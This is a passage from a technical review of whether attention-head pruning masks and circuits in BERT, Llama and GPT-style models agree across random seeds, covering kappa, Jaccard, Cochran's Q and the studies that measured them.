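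Nogueira and colleagues use a conventional scale on which a kappa below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. A poor kappa can still be well above what chance would produce. For five random masks of equal size, kappa is the average of ten pairwise correlations. With 144 heads, each correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{143}$, so kappa has a standard deviation of about 0.026. The lowest kappa that Prasanna and colleagues found for heads, 0.15, is more than five standard deviations above zero. With only 12 MLPs, the standard deviation is about 0.095, so a kappa of 0.15 could easily arise by chance.

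Nogueira and colleagues also give a confidence interval for kappa and a test of whether two kappas differ. Both count each seed as one observation, so a study with five seeds has a sample size of five, however many heads the model has. In simulations with 100 selections, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time, but with five seeds the interval is only a rough guide.

### Jaccard overlap

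The Jaccard index of two masks is the number of heads that both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the table, seeds 1 and 2 share three of six heads (0.5), seeds 1 and 3 share three of five (0.6), and seeds 2 and 3 share two of five (0.4). The average is 0.5. Unlike kappa, the index doesn't count it as agreement when both seeds remove a head.

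It also makes no allowance for luck. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, shows that two random sets of $k$ items out of $n$ have $k^2/n$ items in common on average. If each set holds a share $p = k/n$, they share $np^2$ items and together cover $2np - np^2$. The overlap to expect by chance is therefore close to

$$\frac{np^2}{2np - np^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

If two seeds each keep 50% of the heads at random, their expected agreement is 1/3, so the 0.5 in the example is only about 0.17 above chance. If each keeps 90%, the expected agreement is 0.82.

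### Super-survivors by luck

The made-up table has two super-survivors, H1 and H2. If each seed's heads were selected at random, with the same number kept as in the table, the average number of super-survivors would be $8 \times \frac{5}{8} \times \frac{4}{8} \times \frac{3}{8}$, or about 0.9.

With $d$ heads and $M$ independent seeds that each keep a share $p$, the expected number is $d\,p^M$. For BERT-base's 144 heads and five seeds, luck alone gives the following:

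| Share of heads kept | Plain agreement by chance | Jaccard by chance | Super-survivors by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.54 | 24 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.82 | 85 |

A list of 24 super-survivors (heads kept in all five seeds) would be strong evidence of agreement if each seed kept 50% of its heads, but not if each kept 70%, because chance alone would then produce about 24. Chance can also produce overlap among MLPs. If each seed keeps nine of BERT's 12 MLPs at random, nearly three will survive in all five seeds on average.

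The list can also leave out heads that matter. A head that survives in 90% of seeds has only a 59% chance of surviving in five out of five. Adding seeds removes heads that survived by chance, but it also removes reliable ones. The last column of the table avoids this all-or-nothing cutoff by giving the number of seeds in which each head survived.

### Why Cochran's Q cannot show similarity

Prasanna and colleagues also used Cochran's Q, a test for tables of ones and zeros. Let $R_j$ be the number of heads that seed $j$ keeps, $C_f$ the number of seeds in which head $f$ survives, and $N$ the total number of ones. In the form given by *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012), with $M$ seeds, the statistic is

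$$Q = M(M-1)\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(R_j - \frac{N}{M}\right)^2}{\sum_{f=1}^{d} C_f\,(M - C_f)}$$

If the seeds tend to keep the same number of heads, $Q$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, though this approximation is inaccurate for very small tables. In the example, the seeds keep five, four and three heads, so the sum in the numerator is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. Each of the four heads on which the seeds disagree adds 2 to the sum in the denominator. $Q$ is therefore $6 \times 2/8 = 1.5$, far below the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level.

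The numerator depends only on the sizes of the masks, not on which heads the seeds keep. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library, the test's null hypothesis is that the probability of success is the same for every group. Here each seed is a group and "success" means survival.

The test makes more sense for its usual purpose in machine learning, comparing the accuracy of several classifiers on the same examples. In one case from the documentation of mlxtend's *cochrans_q*, three classifiers get 84, 92 and 92 out of 100 examples right. $Q$ is 7.53, with a p-value of 0.023, so their accuracies differ significantly. A non-significant result would not prove that the classifiers got the same examples right.

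For two masks, $Q$ reduces to $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the number of heads that only the first mask keeps and $c$ the number that only the second keeps. Two extreme cases with 144 heads show how badly this works as a measure of similarity:

| Two masks | Heads treated alike | Kappa | $Q$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps 72 heads, none in common | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| One keeps 72, the other keeps the same 72 and 10 more | 134 | 0.86 | 10 | 0.002 |

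The test finds no difference at all between the masks that have nothing in common and a significant difference between the nearly identical ones, because it compares only how many heads each seed keeps. A significant result shows that the seeds keep different numbers of heads, and a non-significant one shows only that the test found no such difference. Neither result can show that the masks are similar.

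Prasanna and colleagues write that the test did not show the five masks for each task to be "significantly similar", although it did for some pairs of seeds. They probably read a non-significant $Q$ as similarity. If so, they found that the five seeds kept different numbers of heads. This does not show whether the seeds kept the same ones, so their evidence for instability has to come from kappa.

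Transposing the table so that the heads are the groups gives a more useful test. The null hypothesis is then that every head is equally likely to survive, and a significant result means that the seeds favour some heads over others. For masks of equal size, the statistic is exactly $(d-1)\big(1 + \kappa(M-1)\big)$, where $d$ is the number of heads and $M$ is the number of seeds. With 144 heads, five seeds and a kappa of 0.15, it is 229, well above the 5% threshold of about 172, so even this low kappa would mean that the seeds agree more than chance predicts.

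### When masks disagree but scores do not

A mask turns a continuous score into a yes or a no, so a tiny change in score can flip an entry if the head is close to the cut-off. Suppose two seeds give eight heads these importance scores, and each seed keeps the top four:

| Head | Score, seed 1 | Score, seed 2 | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | both |
| H2 | 0.700 | 0.700 | both |
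| H3 | 0.113 | 0.110 | seed 1 |
| H4 | 0.112 | 0.111 | seed 1 |
| H5 | 0.111 | 0.112 | seed 2 |
| H6 | 0.110 | 0.113 | seed 2 |
| H7 | 0.020 | 0.020 | neither |
| H8 | 0.010 | 0.010 | neither |

No score changes by more than 0.003, yet the masks agree on only four of the eight heads, so kappa is 0. If pruning kept two or six heads for each seed, the masks would be identical and kappa would be 1.

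Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability of their masks to many heads having similarly low scores. This is plausible, but their evidence is a histogram of head scores for CoLA, which cannot show whether the same few heads scored high in every seed.

Comparing the scores directly would show this, but an ordinary correlation isn't enough because a few strong heads can dominate it. In the example it is above 0.999. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the heads, is 0.76. (Nogueira and colleagues point out that the average Spearman correlation over pairs of runs has the same form as kappa, with the variance of each item's rank in place of the variance of its survival.) But a swap between two useless heads lowers the rank correlation as much as a swap between two important ones.

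*Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring heads in one run that are also among the $k$ highest in another. Plotting it for every $k$ shows where agreement falls. In the example, it is 100% for the top two, 50% for the top four and 100% for the top six. Random rankings of $d$ heads would overlap by $k/d$ on average, so 50% for the top four of eight heads is no better than chance.

Bootstrap intervals show how precise the scores are. One stores each head's gradient score for each sentence, draws a new set of sentences of the same size with replacement, and averages the scores again. This can be repeated a thousand times without running the model again. If a head is above the cut-off in 55% of the draws, its place in the mask is close to random. The method works only for the first round of pruning, because later rounds need new gradients.

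Those later rounds can magnify a small difference. Kuncheva studied searches that add one feature at a time, and notes that choosing one different feature early on can lead to a completely different path. Ten searches on a dataset of spam emails agreed more when the quality of each candidate set was averaged over 100 evaluations instead of 10. Kuncheva also warns that presenting only one subset may mislead when many different subsets are about equally good.

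Interchangeable components, like heads A and B in the toy model, cause the same problem. Nogueira and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 50 of 100 features were relevant and strongly correlated with one another. With the settings that best fitted the data, their selection method had a stability of 0.34. With other settings, which tended to keep the whole group of correlated features, its stability was 0.98. The error rate was 14% in both cases. The relevant features were the same throughout, so the low agreement came from the selection rule.

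Some measures, called adjusted measures, give credit when two runs choose similar features instead of identical ones. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several of them with an unadjusted measure on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. The adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one, and the only measure without a correction for chance also differed from the rest. Using an adjusted measure on attention heads would require a separate way to decide which heads can replace each other.

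### What can vary between runs

"Different seeds" can mean several things, and each tests a different claim:

| What varies | What stays the same | What disagreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences used for scoring | The fine-tuned model | The scores depend on the sample |
| Random choices in the mask search | The model and the sentences | One model has several masks that are about equally good |
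| Order of the training data | The initial classifier and pre-trained weights | The map depends on the course of fine-tuning |
| Initial weights of the classifier | The data order and pre-trained weights | The map depends on where fine-tuning starts |
| Seed for pre-training | The design and training data | The map is specific to one pre-trained model |

The greedy loop makes no random choices, so running it again on the same model and sentences gives the same mask. Methods that learn random gates can give a new mask each time. Prasanna and colleagues varied the classifier's initial weights between runs.

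Recent work on *circuits*, sets of components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour, separates some of these sources of disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a finite sample, draws new samples and reports the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the effect of using a new batch of similar prompts from the effect of rewording the same prompts. It attributes the changes after rewording to the model's tendency to use different circuits for different templates, a source of disagreement that more data would not remove.

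Changing the pre-training seed creates a problem for the table. Fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model start with the same heads, but heads in the same position in two separately pre-trained models have only that position in common, so one has to match heads by what they do before comparing masks. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) studies heads across models retrained from scratch.

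### Separating noise from real differences

When two fine-tuned models have different masks, the models may really differ, or the scores may be too noisy to give the same mask twice. A nested design can tell these apart:

1. Fine-tune several models, combining each of, say, three classifier initialisations with each of three data orders.
2. For each of the nine models, draw four samples of sentences for scoring.
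3. Run the mask search on every sample, which gives 36 masks. If the search is random, run it more than once per sample.
4. Compare masks from the same model, then masks from different models, always using different samples of sentences.

Scoring the two models on different sentences matters because scores from the same sentences share some random error, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

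The comparison rests on a standard way of splitting a variance. For one head, let $q_m$ be the probability that it survives in model $m$ when the scoring sentences vary, and let $p$ be the average of $q_m$ over models. Then

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[q_m(1-q_m)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_m(q_m)$$

The first term on the right is noise within a model, and the second is real variation between models. Two masks of the same model disagree on the head with probability $2q_m(1-q_m)$, and masks of two different models do so with probability $2p(1-p)$ on average. The share of the disagreement that is noise is the first rate divided by the second, after each is averaged over models and heads.

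For example, suppose half the heads survive pruning and the kappa between two models is 0.2. The models then disagree on 40% of the heads. If two masks of the same model disagree on 36%, nine tenths of the disagreement between the models is noise. If they disagree on only 4%, nine tenths of it reflects differences between the models. Because kappa is 0.2 in both cases, a study needs more than one mask per model to distinguish them.

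Making an extra mask by pruning a frozen model takes far less computation than fine-tuning a new model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides BERT models pre-trained with different seeds, which can be used to add pre-training seeds as an outer level. It also provides a procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, for estimating average performance when the pre-training seed, the fine-tuning seed and the test examples all vary.

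Even a real difference between models may be small, because when scores are nearly tied, a slight change in them can flip many mask entries. Applying each model's mask to the other models is one way to check. If seed 1's mask also preserves 90% of the performance of seed 2's model, then seed 2's model can do without the heads that only its own mask kept.

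## What repeated runs with different random seeds found

Prasanna and colleagues ran their pruning loop five times on each of the nine GLUE tasks, giving the classifier new random weights each time. They kept the pre-trained weights and the sentences used for scoring the same. If a task depends on particular heads, those heads should survive pruning regardless of the classifier's initial weights.

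### A new classifier on the same BERT

Fleiss' kappa for head survival was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. On average 49% of the heads survived, and at that rate the two ends of the range translate as follows:

| | Random masks | Kappa of 0.15 | Kappa of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that two seeds treat alike, out of 144 | 72 | 83 | 95 |
| Probability that a head in one seed's mask is also in another's | 49% | 57% | 65% |

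The classifiers agree on which heads survive only slightly more than expected by chance. Knowing that a head survived with one classifier raises the probability that it survives with another by 8 to 16 percentage points.

In The Gradient, Rogers adds that the standard deviation of survival was between 0.45 and 0.55 for about 70% of the heads. With five seeds, the standard deviation is 0 for a head that survived every time or never, 0.45 for one that survived once or four times, and 0.55 for one that survived two or three times. So the 70% are the heads that survived in some runs but not others. The other 30%, about 43 heads, had the same result in all five runs, whereas random masks would produce only about nine such heads.

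Both figures fit a simple picture. Suppose that a quarter of the heads have a settled fate, half of them always surviving and half never, and that a coin toss decides the rest. Kappa would then be 0.25, and 70% of the heads would have a mixed record. (Five seeds are too few to confirm this picture. If every head had its own probability of surviving, spread smoothly between 0 and 1, the same kappa would go with about 74%.)

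For most tasks, the super-survivors held 10–26% of the model's weights, but random pruning could produce a similar share. If each seed kept 49% of the heads and 75% of the MLPs at random, about four heads and three MLPs would survive all five runs and hold 17% of the weights, nearly all of it in the MLPs. The size of these subnetworks is therefore no evidence that the runs agreed. The number of heads in them is better evidence. If half of the 43 heads with the same outcome in every run were survivors, about 20 heads survived every time, compared with the four expected by chance.

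The maps varied most for WNLI, where all five were completely different from one another. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this to BERT learning no consistent pattern from the task.

They also compared maps between tasks. MRPC and QNLI share over half of their surviving heads, which is close to chance, since two random masks that each keep 49% of the heads would share about 49% of the heads they keep. QQP and MRPC, which both ask whether two sentences mean the same, have 52 to 55 heads in common, and so do QQP and MNLI. Two seeds of a single task would share about 40 to 46 heads if both masks were of average size. This comparison is rough because subnetwork sizes differ between tasks, but it gives little sign that a map reflects its task more than its seed.

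### Two weaker pieces of evidence

With magnitude pruning, the share of weights left in each head or MLP mostly had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across seeds. This is far smaller than the figure for whole heads, but the two aren't comparable, because a share is an average over many weights and can stay steady even if different weights survive each time. A head has about 197,000 weights, and if pruning kept a random half of them each time, the share would vary by only about 0.001.

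Magnitude pruning probably produced stable masks across runs because, as Rogers points out, it mostly follows the size of the pre-trained weights, which all the runs share. Its masks were similar across tasks for the same reason, so their stability is little evidence of what any one task requires.

The Cochran's Q test is also weak evidence. It compares only how many heads each seed keeps, and the pruning loop removes heads in batches of up to 14. Suppose 60% of the heads have the same outcome, kept or pruned, under two seeds. If one seed keeps 14 more heads than the other, $Q$ is 3.4, just under the 3.84 needed for significance, but if it keeps 28 more, $Q$ is 13.6. So the published result may mean only that the loop stopped a round or two earlier for some seeds than for others.

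Different stopping points don't explain the low kappa, however. If two masks of roughly average size differed only because one run stopped a round earlier, kappa would be about 0.8.

### Are most heads equally unimportant?

Prasanna and colleagues argue that the instability arises because most heads and MLPs have similarly low scores at any stage of pruning, so removing one rather than another makes little difference.

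This explanation of why the masks differ is plausible, but the CoLA histogram supporting it covers only the first round of pruning. By the last round, pruning has removed about half of the heads, and the scores of the rest may no longer be flat.

A low score shows, at most, that the model can spare that head while everything else stays in place. When Prasanna and colleagues kept only the super-survivors and did not retrain, accuracy on MNLI fell to the level of always giving the most common label. Each model therefore needed some components that another seed's mask had dropped, so the components that survive under only some seeds are not all useless, though they may be interchangeable. Removing MLPs probably caused much of the drop, which makes this weaker evidence about the heads.

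Prasanna and colleagues conclude from the instability that the good subnetworks depend more on the random initialisation than on the usefulness of particular pre-trained weights. This is hard to reconcile with the flat scores. If the scores are nearly tied, the initialisation may only break the tie. In the toy model, one seed might keep head A and another head B, both of which detect the word "good", but either subnetwork works only because its detector is useful.

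The design also can't show that initialisation matters more than another factor, because the runs didn't deliberately vary anything else. Prasanna and colleagues don't report testing one seed's mask on another seed's model.

A study of a different model gives some support to the idea that heads at the top and bottom of the ranking hold their positions more steadily than those in the middle. In *Picking the Underused Heads*, Liu and Chen (2023) fine-tuned BART-large to summarise chat conversations and computed gradient scores for its heads. The heat maps of head importance were "not exactly the same" across three training runs with different seeds and learning rates. After averaging the scores, Liu and Chen could still pick out heads that were consistently high or low within their layer.

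Masking those heads had the effects their scores predicted. Masking the highest-scoring heads in every layer of a trained model lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, from 49.7 to 48.0, while masking the lowest-scoring ones lowered it only to 49.5. Liu and Chen give no statistic for agreement. They varied the learning rate as well as the seed, so their maps can't show which caused the changes.

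### New seeds on a frozen model

In all these runs, the fine-tuned model changed with the seed. Nam and colleagues instead froze the weights of four Llama 3 models and fitted gates to the heads ten times for each model and type of task. Each fit labels the heads as facilitating (helpful), interfering (harmful) or irrelevant. Because the weights are frozen, any difference between the ten sets of labels must come from fitting the gates.

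The labels changed a great deal. Across all tasks, 84% of the heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but few kept the same label in all ten:

| Task | Facilitating heads, on average | Facilitating in at least one fit | Facilitating in all ten fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 26% | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Common sense | 27% | 57–75% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 53% | 74–81% | 18–38% |

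The ranges cover the four models. Interfering heads were even less consistent. At most 1.3% of the heads in any model or task were interfering in all ten fits, though up to 59% were interfering in at least one.

If each fit on syntax picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% of them would be facilitating at least once in ten fits, and practically none would be facilitating every time. The real labels are more consistent than that, since over a quarter of the heads never facilitated syntax. Requiring a head to facilitate in all ten fits is also a strict standard, because a head with a 90% chance of facilitating in each fit has only a 35% chance of meeting it.

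Dividing the first column by the second gives a less strict measure. Heads that were facilitating for syntax in at least one fit were facilitating in roughly 36% of the fits on average. The figure is about 42% for common sense and about 69% for mathematics. The search therefore seems to have less choice of heads for mathematics, which fits the suggestion by Nam and colleagues that mathematics needs more of the model.

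Some heads facilitated syntax in one fit and interfered with it in another. In the smallest model, 72% of the heads facilitated syntax in at least one fit and 57% interfered with it in at least one. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of the heads must have done both. A head can occasionally do both in a single fit, but Nam and colleagues say this is rare. They conclude that whether a head helps or harms depends on which other heads are active.

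The number of heads in each role did stay constant. Nam and colleagues compared the four models on every task and label and found correlations averaging 99%. The models don't all have the same number of heads, so these correlations must describe the overall spread of scores, not a match between individual heads. Apparently, one can predict quite well how many heads will come out as facilitating in a fit, but not which ones.

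Nam and colleagues take the changing labels as evidence that each model contains several sets of heads that are each enough for the task. This is the most natural reading, because a frozen model can't have changed between fits. But part of the variation could be noise in the fitting. The labels split a continuous score at 0.5, so a head whose gate ends at 0.45 in one fit and 0.55 in the next changes label. A stronger test would round each fit's gates to zero or one and measure the model's accuracy with each of the ten masks.

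Nam and colleagues found other evidence that the labels are more than noise. They used activation patching, which swaps in a head's output from another prompt, to find heads that carry information about simple word tasks and abstract patterns. They then fitted the gates 10 or 20 times per task and took each head's highest facilitation score. The heads found by patching scored significantly higher than the rest. A single fit could have missed some of them, because a head looks irrelevant whenever the fit ends with a set of heads that excludes it.

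The greedy loop returns only one mask per BERT model, even if others would work too. If BERT also contains several sufficient sets of heads and layers, a small change during fine-tuning could make the loop select a different one. The masks from two models would then differ even though the models worked in almost the same way.

### A search that mostly agrees with itself

Repeated searches of a frozen model don't always give such different results. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (*AttentionSwitch*, 2026) trained a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, chooses 20% of its attention heads and learns to turn their outputs up or down. The team trained it with three seeds on each of five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

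Two runs on the same model shared, on average, 74% of their chosen heads. The Jaccard overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.11 for random choices, and ranged only from 0.55 to 0.65 across models. For masks that keep 20% of the heads, an overlap of 0.58 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.67, more than twice the highest value for BERT.

The two results measure different things, though, because a head can be a good place to intervene even if the model doesn't depend on it. The runs also used the same settings, with only 30 training prompts, and if the prompts were the same for all three seeds, they may explain part of the overlap. Even with these shared settings, about a quarter of the chosen heads changed from one run to the next, while performance hardly changed. The models rejected an average of 96.7% of harmful requests over the three seeds, compared with 96.6% in the original run.

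### New examples for the same model

Scoring the model on different examples can also change the mask. Prasanna and colleagues did not vary the examples, but researchers studying circuits have. Most of them score the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

One possible cause is the gradient, which only approximates the effect of an intervention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard therefore measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on a task of naming the right person in a short story. These exact effects varied widely between prompts of the same kind. Gradient approximations added further noise, and choosing a circuit from the averaged scores turned small fluctuations into large differences in the circuit's structure.

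They also drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original one and repeated the whole search on each, for three tasks and three models. The circuits were unstable under nearly every change they tried, including paraphrased prompts and a different way of averaging the scores. A stable map would therefore need both exact measurement and enough examples to average out the differences between them.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compares two gradient-based estimators on four models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits found by the newer method, CEAP, overlapped more from sample to sample and reproduced each model's behaviour about as well as the older method's circuits. Some of the older method's instability therefore came from the method rather than the model.

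Different circuits can also have nearly the same effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives a small example from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The method finds a circuit from contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour, then combines the circuit's parts into vectors that steer the model away from the bad behaviour. With two different samples of examples, the results were as follows:

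| Agreement between the two samples | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit (Jaccard) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Parts of the circuit (Jaccard) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Direction of the steering vectors (cosine) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The circuits for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, overlapped less than those for toxic text, but their steering vectors were more alike. The improvement in behaviour was also nearly the same for both samples. According to the paper, averaging over many parts makes the vector insensitive to exactly which connections the circuit contains. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one pair of samples per behaviour, but they illustrate how a list of parts can vary more than their combined effect.

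Leaving out doubtful components can also produce very stable maps. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image-recognition networks, repeats the search under 1,000 random deletions and includes a component only if it turns up often enough. Across 40 seeds and 100 types of image, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973.

This stability is largely expected, because the seeds changed only the random deletions, and averaging over 1,000 of them removes most of that randomness. The paper describes the result as stable by construction. Still, the approach suits the BERT maps, where a mask must mark every head as kept or removed, even when their scores barely differ. A third category, "undecided", would represent heads with mixed results more accurately.

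### Models trained again from scratch

A new pre-training seed changes every weight in the model, so heads in the same position no longer correspond across runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues studied this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* with 1,210 GPT-style language models. They trained 24 small designs, with two, four or eight layers, 50 times each. They also trained two 12-layer designs five times each, both with 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 small.

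They neither fine-tuned nor pruned these models. Instead they asked whether each head in one copy has a counterpart in the other copies that attends to the same words. For head $i$ in copy $m$, the matching score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's full table of attention weights on prompt $p$, written out as one long vector. The calculation compares the head with every head $j$ in the same layer of another copy, averages the similarity over 100 prompts and keeps the best match. It then averages these best matches over all the other copies. A score of 1 means that every copy has a head with exactly the same attention pattern.

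Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a design with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper designs had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing a head to match a head in any layer of the other copy raised the scores only slightly and left the pattern the same. Longer prompts lowered the scores sharply, so a score from short prompts may overstate how alike two heads are.

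The score has no correction for chance, which makes the dip in the middle hard to interpret. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within each layer of a single model, and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than those in the middle do. If all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will be a good match for any head in the same layer of another copy. This resemblance may therefore explain some of the stability of the early and late layers. The score also measures only where a head attends, and two heads that attend to the same words can pass on different information about them.

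Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer, although the flat-score explanation might suggest that they would be unimportant. They measured each head's importance by switching it off in one copy of the model and recording how much perplexity rose.

They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, which is unsurprising with 8 to 16 heads per layer. With eight heads, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Their suggestion that the most critical components may be the hardest to reproduce therefore goes beyond the evidence. But the result is a reason not to assume that a head without a close match in another copy is dispensable.

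The training algorithm clearly affected how stable the heads were. Bali and colleagues trained half of the designs with Adam, a standard algorithm, and half with AdamW, a version that also keeps shrinking the weights during training. With AdamW, heads were more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while perplexity was nearly unchanged. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well even though one has heads that are much easier to find again when it is retrained with a different random seed.

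They suspect that large weights cause the instability, since layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. In the eight-layer design with eight heads trained with Adam, the correlation was −0.84. Smaller query weights also tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and two heads that attend to everything about equally will have similar attention patterns whatever their function. AdamW's higher scores could partly come from this.

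The residual stream, the running total of all the components' outputs, was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured it differently, using centred kernel alignment, which checks whether the same prompts are similar to each other in both models. Its values aren't on the same scale as the matching score, so the size of the gap means little. But it makes sense that the residual stream would be more stable, because the same work can be spread differently across the heads of two copies and still produce similar totals.

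## Whether the surviving heads have recognisable functions

The set of heads that survive pruning varies a good deal from seed to seed. A pruning map could still be informative if the surviving heads had recognisable functions, such as linking verbs to their objects, and if similar tasks kept the same heads. Voita and colleagues found such heads in a translation model. Prasanna and colleagues looked for them in BERT and found no sign that pruning tends to keep them.

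### The last heads left in a translation model

Before pruning anything, Voita and colleagues ranked the 48 encoder heads by *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method starts from the model's top prediction and works backwards, splitting the credit at each step according to how much each input contributed. In every layer, a few heads received much more credit than the rest. Voita and colleagues looked at where the high-ranking heads directed their attention and described three functions:

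- A *positional* head gives its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was the word just before or just after.
- A *syntactic* head gives its largest weight to a word that stands in a particular grammatical relation to the current one. Its accuracy has to be at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the relation's most common relative position.
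- A *rare-word* head points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

The baseline for syntactic heads is important because related words often stand at a fixed distance from each other, so a head could find many objects just by looking a set number of words ahead. Voita and colleagues used an automatic parser to identify the relations. For English–Russian translation, the best head for each relation did as follows:

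| From → to | News: best head | News: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45% | 35% | 77% | 45% |
| Subject → verb | 52% | 35% | 70% | 45% |
| Verb → object | 78% | 41% | 61% | 46% |
| Object → verb | 73% | 41% | 84% | 46% |
| Noun → adjective | 74% | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Adjective → noun | 82% | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Verb → adverb | 48% | 46% | 38% | 33% |
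| Adverb → verb | 52% | 46% | 42% | 33% |

The evidence for syntactic heads is strong for subjects and objects and much weaker for adjectives and adverbs.

Each model also had one rare-word head, in its first layer, with far more relevance than any other head there. In the subtitles model, this head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences made up entirely of very common words.

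When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder with learned gates, the heads with these functions were removed last. The subtitles model still had every function with 17 of its 48 heads left. A set of 17 heads chosen at random would include the single rare-word head 35% of the time, and would keep every function even less often.

But this doesn't show that 17 of the original heads were performing all these functions before pruning, because the encoder's weights were still being trained during pruning and some heads took on new functions. Voita and colleagues had also identified the three functions by looking at heads that already ranked as important. The pruning result is a useful second check because it uses a different criterion, but it relies on the same kind of model and the same list of functions.

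### The attention patterns of BERT's super-survivors

Prasanna and colleagues took a cruder approach. A head's attention weights for a text form a square grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Plotted as images, these grids tend to look alike, and Kovaleva and colleagues had sorted them into five types:

| Pattern | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|
| Vertical | BERT's special marker tokens and punctuation |
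| Diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these |
| Block | Evenly over one sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | Anything else, varying with the input |

Kovaleva and colleagues reasoned that only heterogeneous attention patterns were likely to capture linguistic structure beyond adjacent words and separators. They therefore treated the share of these patterns as an upper limit on the share of heads that capture such structure. Their estimates of this limit ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP.

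Prasanna and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 400 attention maps that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled by hand, then ran it on maps from 100 examples per task. They also labelled 600 more maps to try *normed* attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a large weight on a short vector has little effect. The classifier's F1 score was 0.81 on raw maps and 0.74 on normed ones.

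Being a super-survivor was almost uncorrelated with having a heterogeneous pattern (0.015 for raw attention and 0.025 for normed attention). In the raw attention maps, super-survivors had considerably more block and vertical patterns than BERT's heads as a whole. In the normed attention maps, 30–40% of their patterns were diagonal for most tasks.

These correlations rule out a strong link but not a weak one. If each of the 144 heads counts once, a correlation has to exceed about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level. Classifier errors and heads that became super-survivors by luck would weaken a real correlation.

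Another reason to expect a low correlation is that a head probably has much the same attention pattern whatever the seed, since Prasanna and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the mix of patterns. About 70% of heads survive under some seeds and not others, and a pattern that stays the same can't explain those differences. At best, it could predict whether the more consistent heads survive.

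### Why the two studies disagree

In The Gradient, Rogers attributes the disagreement to different architectures and different methods of pruning and interpreting heads. The main differences are these:

| | Voita and colleagues | Prasanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Encoder trained for translation | BERT, pre-trained and then fine-tuned |
| Weights during pruning | Encoder weights keep training | All weights stay fixed |
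| Heads examined | Those left as pruning continues | Those that survive with all five seeds |
| Attention to the next word | Counts as a function | Doesn't count as linguistic |
| Evidence of syntax | Agreement with a parser | A map that fits no simple pattern |

The difference in criteria alone could explain much of the disagreement. A positional head in the translation model would have a diagonal pattern in BERT, and Prasanna and colleagues write that diagonal attention in so many important heads "seems redundant". Many of those heads might have a recognisable function by the standard of Voita and colleagues.

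A diagonal head may also track grammar. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched BERT for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal patterns, because related words in English are often next to each other. The number of heads with heterogeneous patterns is therefore not a strict upper limit on the number of linguistic heads, and a heterogeneous pattern doesn't show that a head tracks any grammatical relation.

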